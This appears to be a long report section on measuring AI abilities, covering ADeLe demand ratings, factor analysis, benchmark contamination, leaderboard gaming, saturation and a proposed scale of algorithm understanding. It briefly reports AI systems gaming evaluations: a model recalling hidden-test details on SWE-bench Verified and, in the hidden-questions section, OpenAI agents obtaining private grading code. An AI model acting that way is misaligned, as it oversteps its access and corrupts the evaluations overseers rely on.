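Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests specifically for AI. They compare using human tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot is dead. An intelligence or personality test likewise produces a number for a language model, but researchers established what that number means by studying people. Even among people, a test designed for one group may not suit another. The SAT, designed for older adolescents, would be a poor test for young children.

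Their example is a personality item on whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in the answers. In 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained only 6%. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item can't be used to measure a model's personality.

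They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence because it sets differences among 470 people against random variation in one model's answers. One person who took the questionnaire a hundred times might not reproduce the pattern found across people either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those out. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute.

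Their argument about risk is more convincing. A result supports a claim only if the claim could easily have failed the test. People's average scores on five personality traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many careless ways of answering produce a similar average. Someone who answers 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet" scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second, which is reverse-scored. The average is an unremarkable 3, although the answers contradict each other. Sühr and colleagues report that models trained to follow instructions can also choose the same option for an item and its reverse.

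The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks as a way to rank models. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracies changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this use but say that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. They don't think it justifies comparisons with people, because a model's lead over people on one task may not hold on another. For the five-level scale, this makes "model A scores higher than model B" a safer conclusion than "model A understands Euclid's algorithm as well as an undergraduate".

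Even comparisons between models can go wrong. MMLU has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. If training on legal texts raised a model's law score by 10 percentage points and lowered its chemistry score by 50, the model would still gain about 25 correct answers overall. Few people would say its general ability had improved. A test of algorithms with twenty questions on sorting and two on networks would have the same flaw.

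### Attitudes and right answers

Much of the evidence against giving human tests to models comes from questionnaires, which have no right answers. Jung and colleagues found that answers were least consistent when they reversed the order of the options, which should make almost no difference. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, kept 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one. Within a model family, larger models tended to score as less racist on the questionnaire but to show more racial bias when recommending neighborhoods. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger safety training that subtler tasks don't.

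That explanation hardly applies to greatest common divisors, since no safety training discourages a model from answering 22. But a preference for "yes", or for whichever option comes first, can distort answers to any question that offers a choice, and Sühr and colleagues list sensitivity to answer order among the known problems of ordinary benchmarks. So the five-level scale should ask for a number, an example or an explanation wherever it can. Some Level 5a questions, such as whether two algorithms always give the same output, are hard to ask without a yes or no. Each should appear twice with opposite wording, in this case once asking whether the algorithms always agree and once whether they ever differ. A test-taker that always says yes would then get half of the questions right, but never both questions in a pair.

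Even when a test has right answers, the same score can support different conclusions about a person and a model. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam. People who pass have usually studied law for years, and we expect them to know not to cite cases that don't exist. Sühr and colleagues mention a Wyoming judge who sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake, AI-generated cases. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how a model could answer exam questions correctly and still lack something that nearly everyone who passes has. The work on keystones raised the same worry about definitions.

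So the results on attitudes apply only partly to a test of algorithms. Getting the GCD right doesn't establish how much else a test-taker can do, and this can differ between students and models.

### Factors that may reflect size

Factor analysis is a common way to look for the abilities behind test scores, using a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many scores. The results are fairly stable for people but have varied between studies of models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an analysis of 29 models that found three factors, labeled language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. A later analysis of 591 models found a single general factor behind about two thirds of the variation. The two analyses also used different benchmarks, so the choice of models may not fully explain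 the difference.

Kearns gives several reasons to doubt that language models form a population in the usual sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests. The models on the market change much faster than human abilities do. Models also differ enormously in size, meaning the number of parameters that training adjusts, and size strongly affects their scores on most tasks.

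Differences in model size alone can produce a factor. Suppose 20% of small models and 80% of large ones can trace Euclid's algorithm, and the same percentages can explain it. Suppose also that the two skills are unrelated among models of the same size. In a sample with equal numbers of small and large models, the skills still correlate at 0.36. Similarly, in a group of children aged 6 to 16, those with bigger feet will tend to know more words.

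Kearns studied 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In a standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then tried a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences the factors and the factors influence the scores. He also replaced the straight-line relation between factors and scores with an S-shaped one, because scores can't rise above 100%. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

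The switch to an S-shaped relation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. When Kearns used the S-shaped relation without information about size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as when he included size. This weakens the case that the dominant factor was mostly size. The new factors also still correlate with size. When Kearns used them to predict scores on tasks he had left out, the average error was lower than with a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

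A factor that correlates with model size may still be a real ability, since increasing a model's size may produce that ability. But size makes it harder to test whether the levels of the five-level scale build on each other. If models that reach Level 4 nearly always pass Level 2 as well, this may be because large models do well on everything rather than because Level 4 requires Level 2. Comparing models of about the same size would test the order better.

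### Rating the questions instead of comparing the test-takers

The most promising alternative is to rate the questions themselves. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated how much of each ability each question requires, without looking at who can answer it. They call these ratings demand levels and the collection of questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

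They wrote 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning (which includes applying algorithms), and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the formal sciences. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or online, and volume depends on how long a fully competent person would need. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example tasks per level. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally isn't looking. Asking where Sally will look for it might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

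GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use these ratings to measure a model's ability. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand, fit an S-shaped curve, and take the level at which the model succeeds 50% of the time as its ability. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, 3,785 questions remained, and the ability was 4.3.

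Llama got 62% of those questions right. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would bring that percentage below 40%, but Llama's ability score would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. The score also doesn't depend on which other models take the test, because each question's difficulty is determined by reading the question. In the Rasch model, difficulty is calculated from people's answers, so a new group of test-takers can change it. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which profiles 21 models, lists this independence as one of the method's main advantages.

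Rating volume separately would also help with disputes like the one over the Tower of Hanoi, where extra discs add mostly volume. Similarly, ten easy additions are harder to get right than one if a single mistake means no marks, though they require no more mathematical ability. Claims that models can or can't reason often depend on such differences. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports that the same model can score above 90% on reasoning tests with low demands and below 15% on more demanding ones.

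#### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple statistical program on the 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two programs that used the question's text, one built on a fine-tuned language model and the other on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings).

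The measure is AUROC. Pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, both at random. AUROC is the chance that the program gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. These are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
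|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings have no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they gain one as the questions become less familiar, as we would expect if the ratings capture something general about what makes a question hard. However, for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, their AUROC on new benchmarks was only 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think predictions get worse on new benchmarks mainly because their own questions cover too few combinations of demands and include too few very hard ones.

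Microsoft says the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure may come from the preprint's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, but that score is for familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions. The preprint's AUROC for new tasks is 0.85.

### Limits of the demand ratings

Only five people checked the rubrics. Their agreement, measured by the r_WG index, averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.70 for knowledge of the social sciences to 0.91 for three of the demands. If the index used the usual baseline of six equally likely levels, 0.83 means ratings typically differed from the group's average by about 0.7 of a level. That is close enough to tell level 1 from level 4, but not always level 3 from level 4.

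The five raters then reached a consensus, and its agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86, according to Zhou and colleagues. They call this figure an r_WG score in one place and a rank correlation in another. The two measures are quite different, since r_WG can be high even when raters hardly distinguish between questions. Either way, agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct. Zhou and colleagues say that the levels have no ground truth, and they treat successful prediction as further support.

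GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so it might have given high ratings to the questions it found hard itself. It was the most predictable of the 15, but this is not evidence that its ratings favored it, because it was also the most predictable for the two programs that used only the text of the questions.

The ability estimates for the strongest models are less certain than they look, because the battery has almost no questions above level 5. The best models still succeeded on many questions at that level, and some of their abilities came out above it. Zhou and colleagues fit each curve so that success falls to about zero at level 20, and they give this assumption half the total weight, so an ability of 6 depends partly on that choice. Harder questions would fix this, and the team plans to extend the scales beyond 5.

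The most serious gap for comparisons with people is that all 15 test-takers were language models. Measurement invariance requires that a student and a model that both have a logical reasoning ability of 3 have the same chance of answering a new question correctly, and we don't know whether they would. Two of the ratings give reason to expect a difference. Volume is rated by the time a person would need, but fifty minutes of arithmetic tires a person, whereas a model finishes in seconds and may fail because small errors accumulate. The difference is even greater for atypicality, because a question that appears all over the internet is familiar to most models but may be new to a student.

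The *ADELE technical blog*, by members of the team, justifies choosing the abilities in advance by suggesting that humans, animals and machines may share a moderate number of basic ones. Sühr and colleagues want evidence before anyone assumes this, and expect that some traits worth measuring in models will have no human equivalent. For models, the prediction results favor the team. Researchers could test whether the abilities mean the same in people by giving students a few hundred of the questions and checking whether the ratings predict their answers as well as they predict models' answers.

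### Placing algorithm questions on a demand scale

Understanding an algorithm is not one of the 18 demands, but someone could write a rubric for it. Carrying out given steps might be level 1, writing instructions that work for any input level 2, finding an input with a particular property level 3, and constructing a counterexample to a plausible claim level 4. Proving something new about an unfamiliar algorithm might be level 5. Raters would apply this rubric to each question along with those for volume and atypicality. The ratings in this table are invented:

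| Question | Algorithmic reasoning | Volume | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find GCD(24, 15) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trace Euclid's algorithm on two fifty-digit numbers | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Write Euclid's algorithm as a function | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Write the version with nearest multiples | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Show by example why Ford-Fulkerson needs reverse capacity | 4 | 3 | 2 |

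The fifty-digit GCD trace usually takes about a hundred divisions, so most people would fail it, yet it requires no more understanding than GCD(24, 15). It might look harder than the Ford-Fulkerson question in a test that measures difficulty only by who succeeds. A program can measure some demands without a rater, such as the number of divisions and digits. Those counts would have shown that the versions of the harder GCD question in the 2024 trial were uneven.

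Comparing results on two questions that differ only in atypicality, like the two functions in the table, can also help check for bias. Suppose a group of students succeeds half the time at level 3.0 on familiar questions and 2.9 on unfamiliar ones, while a model does so at 4.3 and 3.4. The model's lead is 1.3 levels on familiar questions but only 0.5 on unfamiliar ones. The smaller lead is the better guide to how the model would handle a new algorithm. This comparison works for a single model, but it requires enough questions at each level.

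Researchers could also use the ratings to test whether a general scale of algorithm understanding makes sense. They could measure abilities on sorting, searching and greatest common divisors, then predict who will get each network-flow question right. An AUROC around 0.81, the average Zhou and colleagues achieved on new tasks, would suggest that understanding carries over from one algorithm to another. If the AUROC were close to 0.5, a level earned on Euclid's algorithm would be almost no help in predicting performance on Ford-Fulkerson, and the scale would have to report a separate level for every algorithm.

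## What happens to benchmarks once they are popular

A test-taker's level on Euclid's algorithm can predict performance on other algorithms only if nobody has prepared the test-taker specifically for the Euclid questions. Few developers prepare their models for an obscure test, but once a benchmark is popular, customers compare scores on it and developers have good reasons to raise them.

Suppose a model can answer 60% of all the questions a benchmark might contain. If half of the actual questions are in its training data, which is called contamination, and it gets all of those right, it will score 80%. Without copying any questions, the developer could also train the model on thousands of questions of the same few forms. The model might then score 80% on the benchmark and still only 60% on other kinds of questions. Or the developer could test several versions of the model and publish only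 the best result. Saturation can spoil a benchmark even when no score is inflated. If the best models all score 98% or 99%, the benchmark can no longer show which of them is better.

### Leaked questions

One way to measure contamination is to write new problems like those in the benchmark and compare scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, describes GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems similar in style and difficulty to the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets, so the drops were probably not just due to harder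 problems.

SWE-bench Verified is a more recent case. It has 500 tasks based on real bug reports in open-source Python projects, and a model's fix has to pass hidden tests. OpenAI released it in 2024 and stopped reporting its scores in February 2026, for reasons explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). The company had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

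Faulty tests made this knowledge more useful. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not.

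If a model can recall a few of a benchmark's tasks, it has seen them, but this doesn't show how much its score rose as a result. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect by leaking answers on purpose. Each task had four options, and the right one depended on an arbitrary private fact, so skill didn't help. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks. The copies scored about 25% on tasks whose facts they hadn't seen, the same as guessing, and between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points higher on the others, depending on the model and the type of task. The sizes of these gains depend on the set-up, since Singh applied the extra training at reduced strength. But the effect of a leak can vary threefold even under similar conditions, so no standard deduction for contamination would be fair to every model.

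#### Why leaks are hard to detect

Benchmark questions can leak into training data as exact copies, paraphrases, the document a question came from, or later discussions of the benchmark (*Excess Separability*, 2026). For the Fibonacci question at Level 5b, the source document could be any textbook chapter on Euclid's algorithm. Searching the training data for matching text misses paraphrases, and outsiders rarely have access to the data.

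Researchers have therefore tried to use a model's behavior to detect whether a benchmark leaked into its training data, for instance by checking whether the model predicts the benchmark's text suspiciously well. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models and found that they were right in 201 of 335 cases. The most successful method compares the benchmark with similar texts that were definitely not in the training data, but it often raised false alarms when the two sets differed in other ways. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace disclosure of the training data.

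Small benchmarks are especially hard to audit. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest leaked share that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions, and e is the typical gap between the detector's scores for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. With e = 0.5, the smallest detectable share is 16% for 1,000 questions and 50% for 100. Reid and Vempala's survey has twelve questions at Levels 4 and 5, for which the formula gives 144%, so an audit would probably miss the leak even if the model had seen all twelve. These figures are only a guide, because the formula was unreliable for small samples in all nine cases where Shihab and colleagues tested it directly. Even so, a finding of "no contamination" on twelve questions would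 mean very little. It would also soon be out of date. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark that is clean today may be in the next collection of web pages.

### Training on similar tasks

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type any request they like, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A model's score depends on how often it wins and against which models. The benchmark is easier to prepare for than it was supposed to be, because some requests recur. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

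They also tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They trained three copies of a small model for the same length of time, changing only the mix of data, and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the Arena. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when 70% of the data came from the Arena. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

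Many of these researchers work at Cohere, a company with models on the Arena, and the Arena's operators dispute several of their claims. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set graded by a language model, so a gain on it doesn't show that a model would do better with human voters. This is a fair objection to treating the ArenaHard gain as evidence about the Arena, but it doesn't affect the more general finding that training on one kind of request can double a model's success on such requests without improving its results on a different test.

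Developers could train models for the five-level scale in the same way, because its marking scheme is public. A developer could have a language model grade thousands of explanations by the scheme's three criteria and train another model to score higher. An accurate but dry explanation of Euclid's algorithm gets 0.67. Adding a friendly tone and an analogy with ropes could raise that to 2. This would improve the model's writing, which a school might welcome, without making the model any better at using the algorithm.

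### Choosing which scores to publish

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would get 80% of Level 4a questions right in the long run. On a test with 20 such questions, the best of the ten will score about 93% on average, through luck. On a test with 500 questions, it will score about 83%. If the developer publishes only the best result, readers will overestimate the model, more so on a shorter test.

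Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on the Arena in the weeks before the company released Llama 4. Meta did not have to publish the models' scores. To see how much submitting several models could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

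LMArena replies, correctly, that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error, but a developer who can pick the higher score still benefits from the difference. The company's better argument is that voting continues after release, so the advantage of a lucky start soon fades. It estimates that advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an equally good model. A fixed test such as the five-level survey gets no new votes that could correct a lucky result.

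The best score on a leaderboard is likely to be too high even if no developer selects anything, because the model in first place usually got there partly through luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of each benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models. The top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks, and by 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Thirteen of the 173 models could plausibly belong in the top group.

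Keeping the questions secret doesn't help with this problem, because secret questions are also a limited sample. Longer tests help, and so does retesting the winner on new questions.

### Scores at the ceiling

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 benchmarks. They compared the best model with the fifth best:

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

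The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

This count depends heavily on the researchers' decision to treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate. Suppose the top scores on a 400-question test are 95% and 92%. The index is 0.86 (high) if the test is treated as having 20 questions and 0.05 (low) if all 400 are counted. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order hardly changed. The index is therefore safer for comparing benchmarks than for claiming that half of them are worn out.

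Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less so. The effect of size comes partly from the saturation formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were not clearly less saturated than multiple-choice ones, and using questions built from templates did not clearly reduce saturation either. The four benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as the public ones, but four is too small a sample to support a conclusion.

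Scores can also rise fast. FrontierMath's Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, most of which its operator, Epoch AI, keeps private. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

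This is the good kind of saturation, where scores are high because models can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues make the same distinction and object only when scores bunch together for other reasons, such as too few questions. A driving test is still useful if most candidates pass, because its purpose is to keep unsafe drivers off the road, not to find the best driver. Similarly, a school that needs a tutor at Level 4 doesn't care whether ten models have reached it. The ceiling matters to people who want to compare the best models or follow their progress.

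Even when the survey was new, doctoral students had almost no room to score higher. On Euclid's algorithm, those in the 2024 trial averaged the full 2.00 on six of the seven parts and 1.83 on the other. If a model now did equally well, we could not tell from its score whether it had just matched these students or was far ahead of them.

### When preparation does no harm

Teachers often prepare students for tests, and few people object if the students learn the subject. A student who practices Euclid's algorithm on fifty pairs of numbers before an exam will probably still be able to use it afterwards. Likewise, training a model on a million generated greatest common divisor (GCD) problems may make it good at finding GCDs, in which case its higher score is accurate. On this view, how the model acquired the skill is irrelevant as long as the skill transfers to questions outside the training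 data.

This seems right, but success on a reworded question is not enough evidence of transfer. In Singh's leak experiment, the models that had seen the answers kept an advantage of 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were phrased differently, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the surrounding database or program had a different form. Those tasks required only remembering an arbitrary fact, so a model can recognize a familiar question in new words and recall its answer without understanding anything.

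New questions that need new answers are better evidence of skill. The strongest models' results on GSM1k suggest that they could solve word problems, whether or not they had seen GSM8K. The fall in MMLU scores after training on Arena data is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and practice at answering users' requests is unlikely to add knowledge.

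An experiment could measure transfer for the five-level scale. Researchers would train one copy of an open model on Euclid questions at every level and another copy on the same amount of unrelated mathematics. They would then test both copies on Euclid questions with new numbers, the version with nearest multiples, and an algorithm that neither had seen. If the first copy led by 30, 25 and 2 points on these three sets, the training would have taught it Euclid's algorithm but little about algorithms in general. A high level on Euclid would then be an accurate measure of how well the model understands that algorithm, but not of its general algorithmic understanding.

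Explanations need a different check, because a model trained on the rubric will write well about any algorithm. Researchers could give 100 beginners an explanation written before the training and another 100 an explanation written after it, then ask them all to find GCD(462, 946). If 50% of the first group and 70% of the second succeeded, the difference would exceed the margin of error of about 14 points, and the training would have made the explanations more useful as well as more pleasing to graders.

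### Defending the five-level scale

The survey questions are public, and a graduate student could write good answers to the twelve questions at Levels 4 and 5 in an afternoon, so a popular version of the scale would need better protection.

#### Generated questions

Random numbers, which the 2024 trial already used for GPT's calculations, take almost no effort to generate and protect Levels 1 and 2 well. The main drawback is that some pairs are harder than others, but a program can prevent this by choosing pairs that need the same number of divisions.

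Changing the numbers in a question helps less at the higher levels. At Level 4a, a program could replace the famous 55 with 1,000 and find the right answer by trying every smaller number. But the function at Level 3 and the explanations at Levels 4b and 5b don't depend on the numbers. Although a question writer can change the beginner's age or hobbies, a model can adapt a stock answer just as easily.

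#### New algorithms

Explanations are harder to prepare if the algorithm itself is new. Here is the kind of procedure a question writer might come up with. Lay numbered cards in a row. Going from left to right, find the first card that is lower than the card before it, and move it to the front. Repeat this until the cards are in order. Starting from 1, 2, 4, 3:

- 3, 1, 2, 4
- 1, 3, 2, 4
- 2, 1, 3, 4
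- 1, 2, 3, 4

This small procedure is enough for questions at every level. Tracing it is a Level 2 task. A Level 4a question could ask which order of four cards takes the most moves (the answer is 4, 1, 2, 3, which takes seven). A Level 5b question could ask why 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 takes twice as many moves as 1, 2, 4, 3, although it has only one more card.

Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, has already used the procedure under the name "First Sort". A question writer therefore has to search for earlier versions as well as prove the answers, write a rubric and test the questions on people. This could easily take a week or more per algorithm, and the algorithm is no longer new after its first use.

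Using new algorithms also changes what the test measures. Reid and Vempala's definitions concern an algorithm the test-taker already knows, but here the test-taker reads the rules in the question, so the score would measure how well someone comes to understand an unfamiliar procedure. That may be more useful to a company whose code is full of such procedures, and it makes comparisons between students and models fairer, since neither has seen the algorithm before.

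#### Hidden questions

Hiding a test keeps developers from copying its questions, but outsiders then can't check it for mistakes. SWE-bench Verified still had serious flaws after three experts had reviewed each task, and OpenAI found them only through a further audit. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a model that runs on its developer's computers receives the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that developers who connect their models to the Arena this way can collect every request the models receive. The answers also need protection. In July 2026, OpenAI agents obtained private grading code from the company's research computers, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

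#### Regular replacement

New questions every year would limit the damage from leaks, but they would make it hard to compare one year with the next. Suppose a model answers half of this year's Level 5 questions correctly. If next year's are half a unit harder on the Rasch scale, the same model will get only 38% and will seem to have become worse.

Exam boards repeat some questions in each edition so that they can compare groups that took different editions. If a new group does better on the repeated questions, it is probably more able. If new AI models do better, the questions may instead have leaked. A safer way to link editions would be to keep a few open models unchanged and give them every new edition, along with a new group of students. Commercial models are less suitable because they disappear. Of 243 public models on the Arena, 205 had all but stopped receiving votes without any announcement.

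Replacement questions also bring new mistakes. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A model that passed only the sound tasks could have scored at most about 70%, so the top model must have passed some broken ones. The audit found that some tests accepted incomplete fixes, which may explain how.

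#### Canary strings and passwords

A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. This takes little effort, but it works only if developers cooperate, and people who discuss a question on a forum are unlikely to copy the code. OpenAI also recommends putting a password on the files, which stops web crawlers from collecting them but is a small nuisance for researchers. Neither measure protects against copies of the survey that are already in circulation.

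#### Independent administration

Selective reporting is easier to prevent than leaks. An outside organization could run the test, require developers to register each version beforehand, and publish every result. Singh and colleagues propose similar rules for the Arena, with a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena has agreed to a weaker rule. If a developer tests more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score will count as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

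Outside administration requires staff, computing and the consent of developers, who may refuse if they expect a bad result. Outside administrators also can't know what a model saw in training. For the five-level scale, a reasonable combination would be to publish the questions on Euclid's algorithm for practice and have an independent group test every model on two or three new algorithms each year. This would cost more than reusing the survey, but the results would be much harder to dismiss.

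### AI systems that invent algorithms

Even a well-protected Level 5 may be too easy for the best AI systems. At that level, the test-taker has to say whether a variant of Euclid's algorithm gives the same answers as the original, while the best systems now produce algorithms of their own. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. In November, it released a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). For large matrices, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the new method, compared with eight with the schoolbook method. OpenAI also released an AI-generated algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of linear limits. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does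 not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, who works on such algorithms, calls this one of the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026).

An obvious response would be to add a sixth level for invention. The revised Bloom's taxonomy is a precedent, with "create" as its highest category. A sixth level would also fit Wilkenfeld's idea of understanding as useful manipulation, since many new algorithms come from changing old ones. Someone who sees which step of an algorithm wastes time is well placed to improve it.

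People can invent an algorithm without understanding it well. George Dantzig devised the simplex method for linear programming in 1947, and it was soon in wide use. Victor Klee and George Minty didn't show until 1972 that it can take an exponential number of steps, and a convincing explanation of why it is still fast in practice came around 2001. A computer can also find a new algorithm by generating millions of candidates and testing each one, with little understanding of why the winner works. Conversely, most lecturers who understand Euclid's algorithm perfectly have never invented an important algorithm.

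Invention is also hard to test. Once a result is public, nobody can use it as a question again, and nearly all students would score zero. So it seems better to treat invention as a separate ability and raise the scale's ceiling with harder algorithms, perhaps making it open-ended like ADeLe's. The new linear programming algorithm would be a good candidate. Test-takers could explain what each step is for, construct an input on which a simplified version fails, and work out which steps still work if one of the assumptions is dropped. The system that invented the algorithm should take the test too, in a fresh chat without its earlier notes. If it did badly, that would be strong evidence that invention and understanding are different abilities.

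## How benchmarks are validated and adopted in practice

Someone would have to decide that the five-level scale was worth the cost of writing new algorithms every year and paying outsiders to run the test. Benchmarks can win users without much evidence that their scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Many benchmark makers publish little such evidence, and developers have relied on benchmarks whose serious flaws were discovered only long after release.

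### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues looked for such evidence in papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They started with 46,114 papers and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They then used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

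| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compare results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many meanings, so a benchmark can define it clearly and still measure something other than what its users mean by the word. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

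A second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, and the mean Brennan-Prediger kappa was 0.524. This kappa assumes that people who guess choose every option equally often, so 0.524 means that two reviewers agree about 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question and about 64% on a question with four options. Researchers usually want an alpha, a similar measure of agreement, of at least 0.667, so even experts on benchmarks agree only moderately about them.

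Disagreement of this size distorts the smallest figures most. Suppose each reviewer independently gets 14% of yes-or-no answers wrong, which would produce 76% agreement. If only 3% of the papers used statistics, the reviewers would report about 16%, because they would wrongly count 14% of the rest. A true share of 55% would be reported as 54%. The actual error for statistics is probably much smaller, since it is easier to see whether a paper has error bars than whether its definition is contested. Still, it seems safer to conclude that few benchmarks use statistics than to rely on the exact figure.

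The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified, so it describes the benchmarks academics publish better than the ones developers use.

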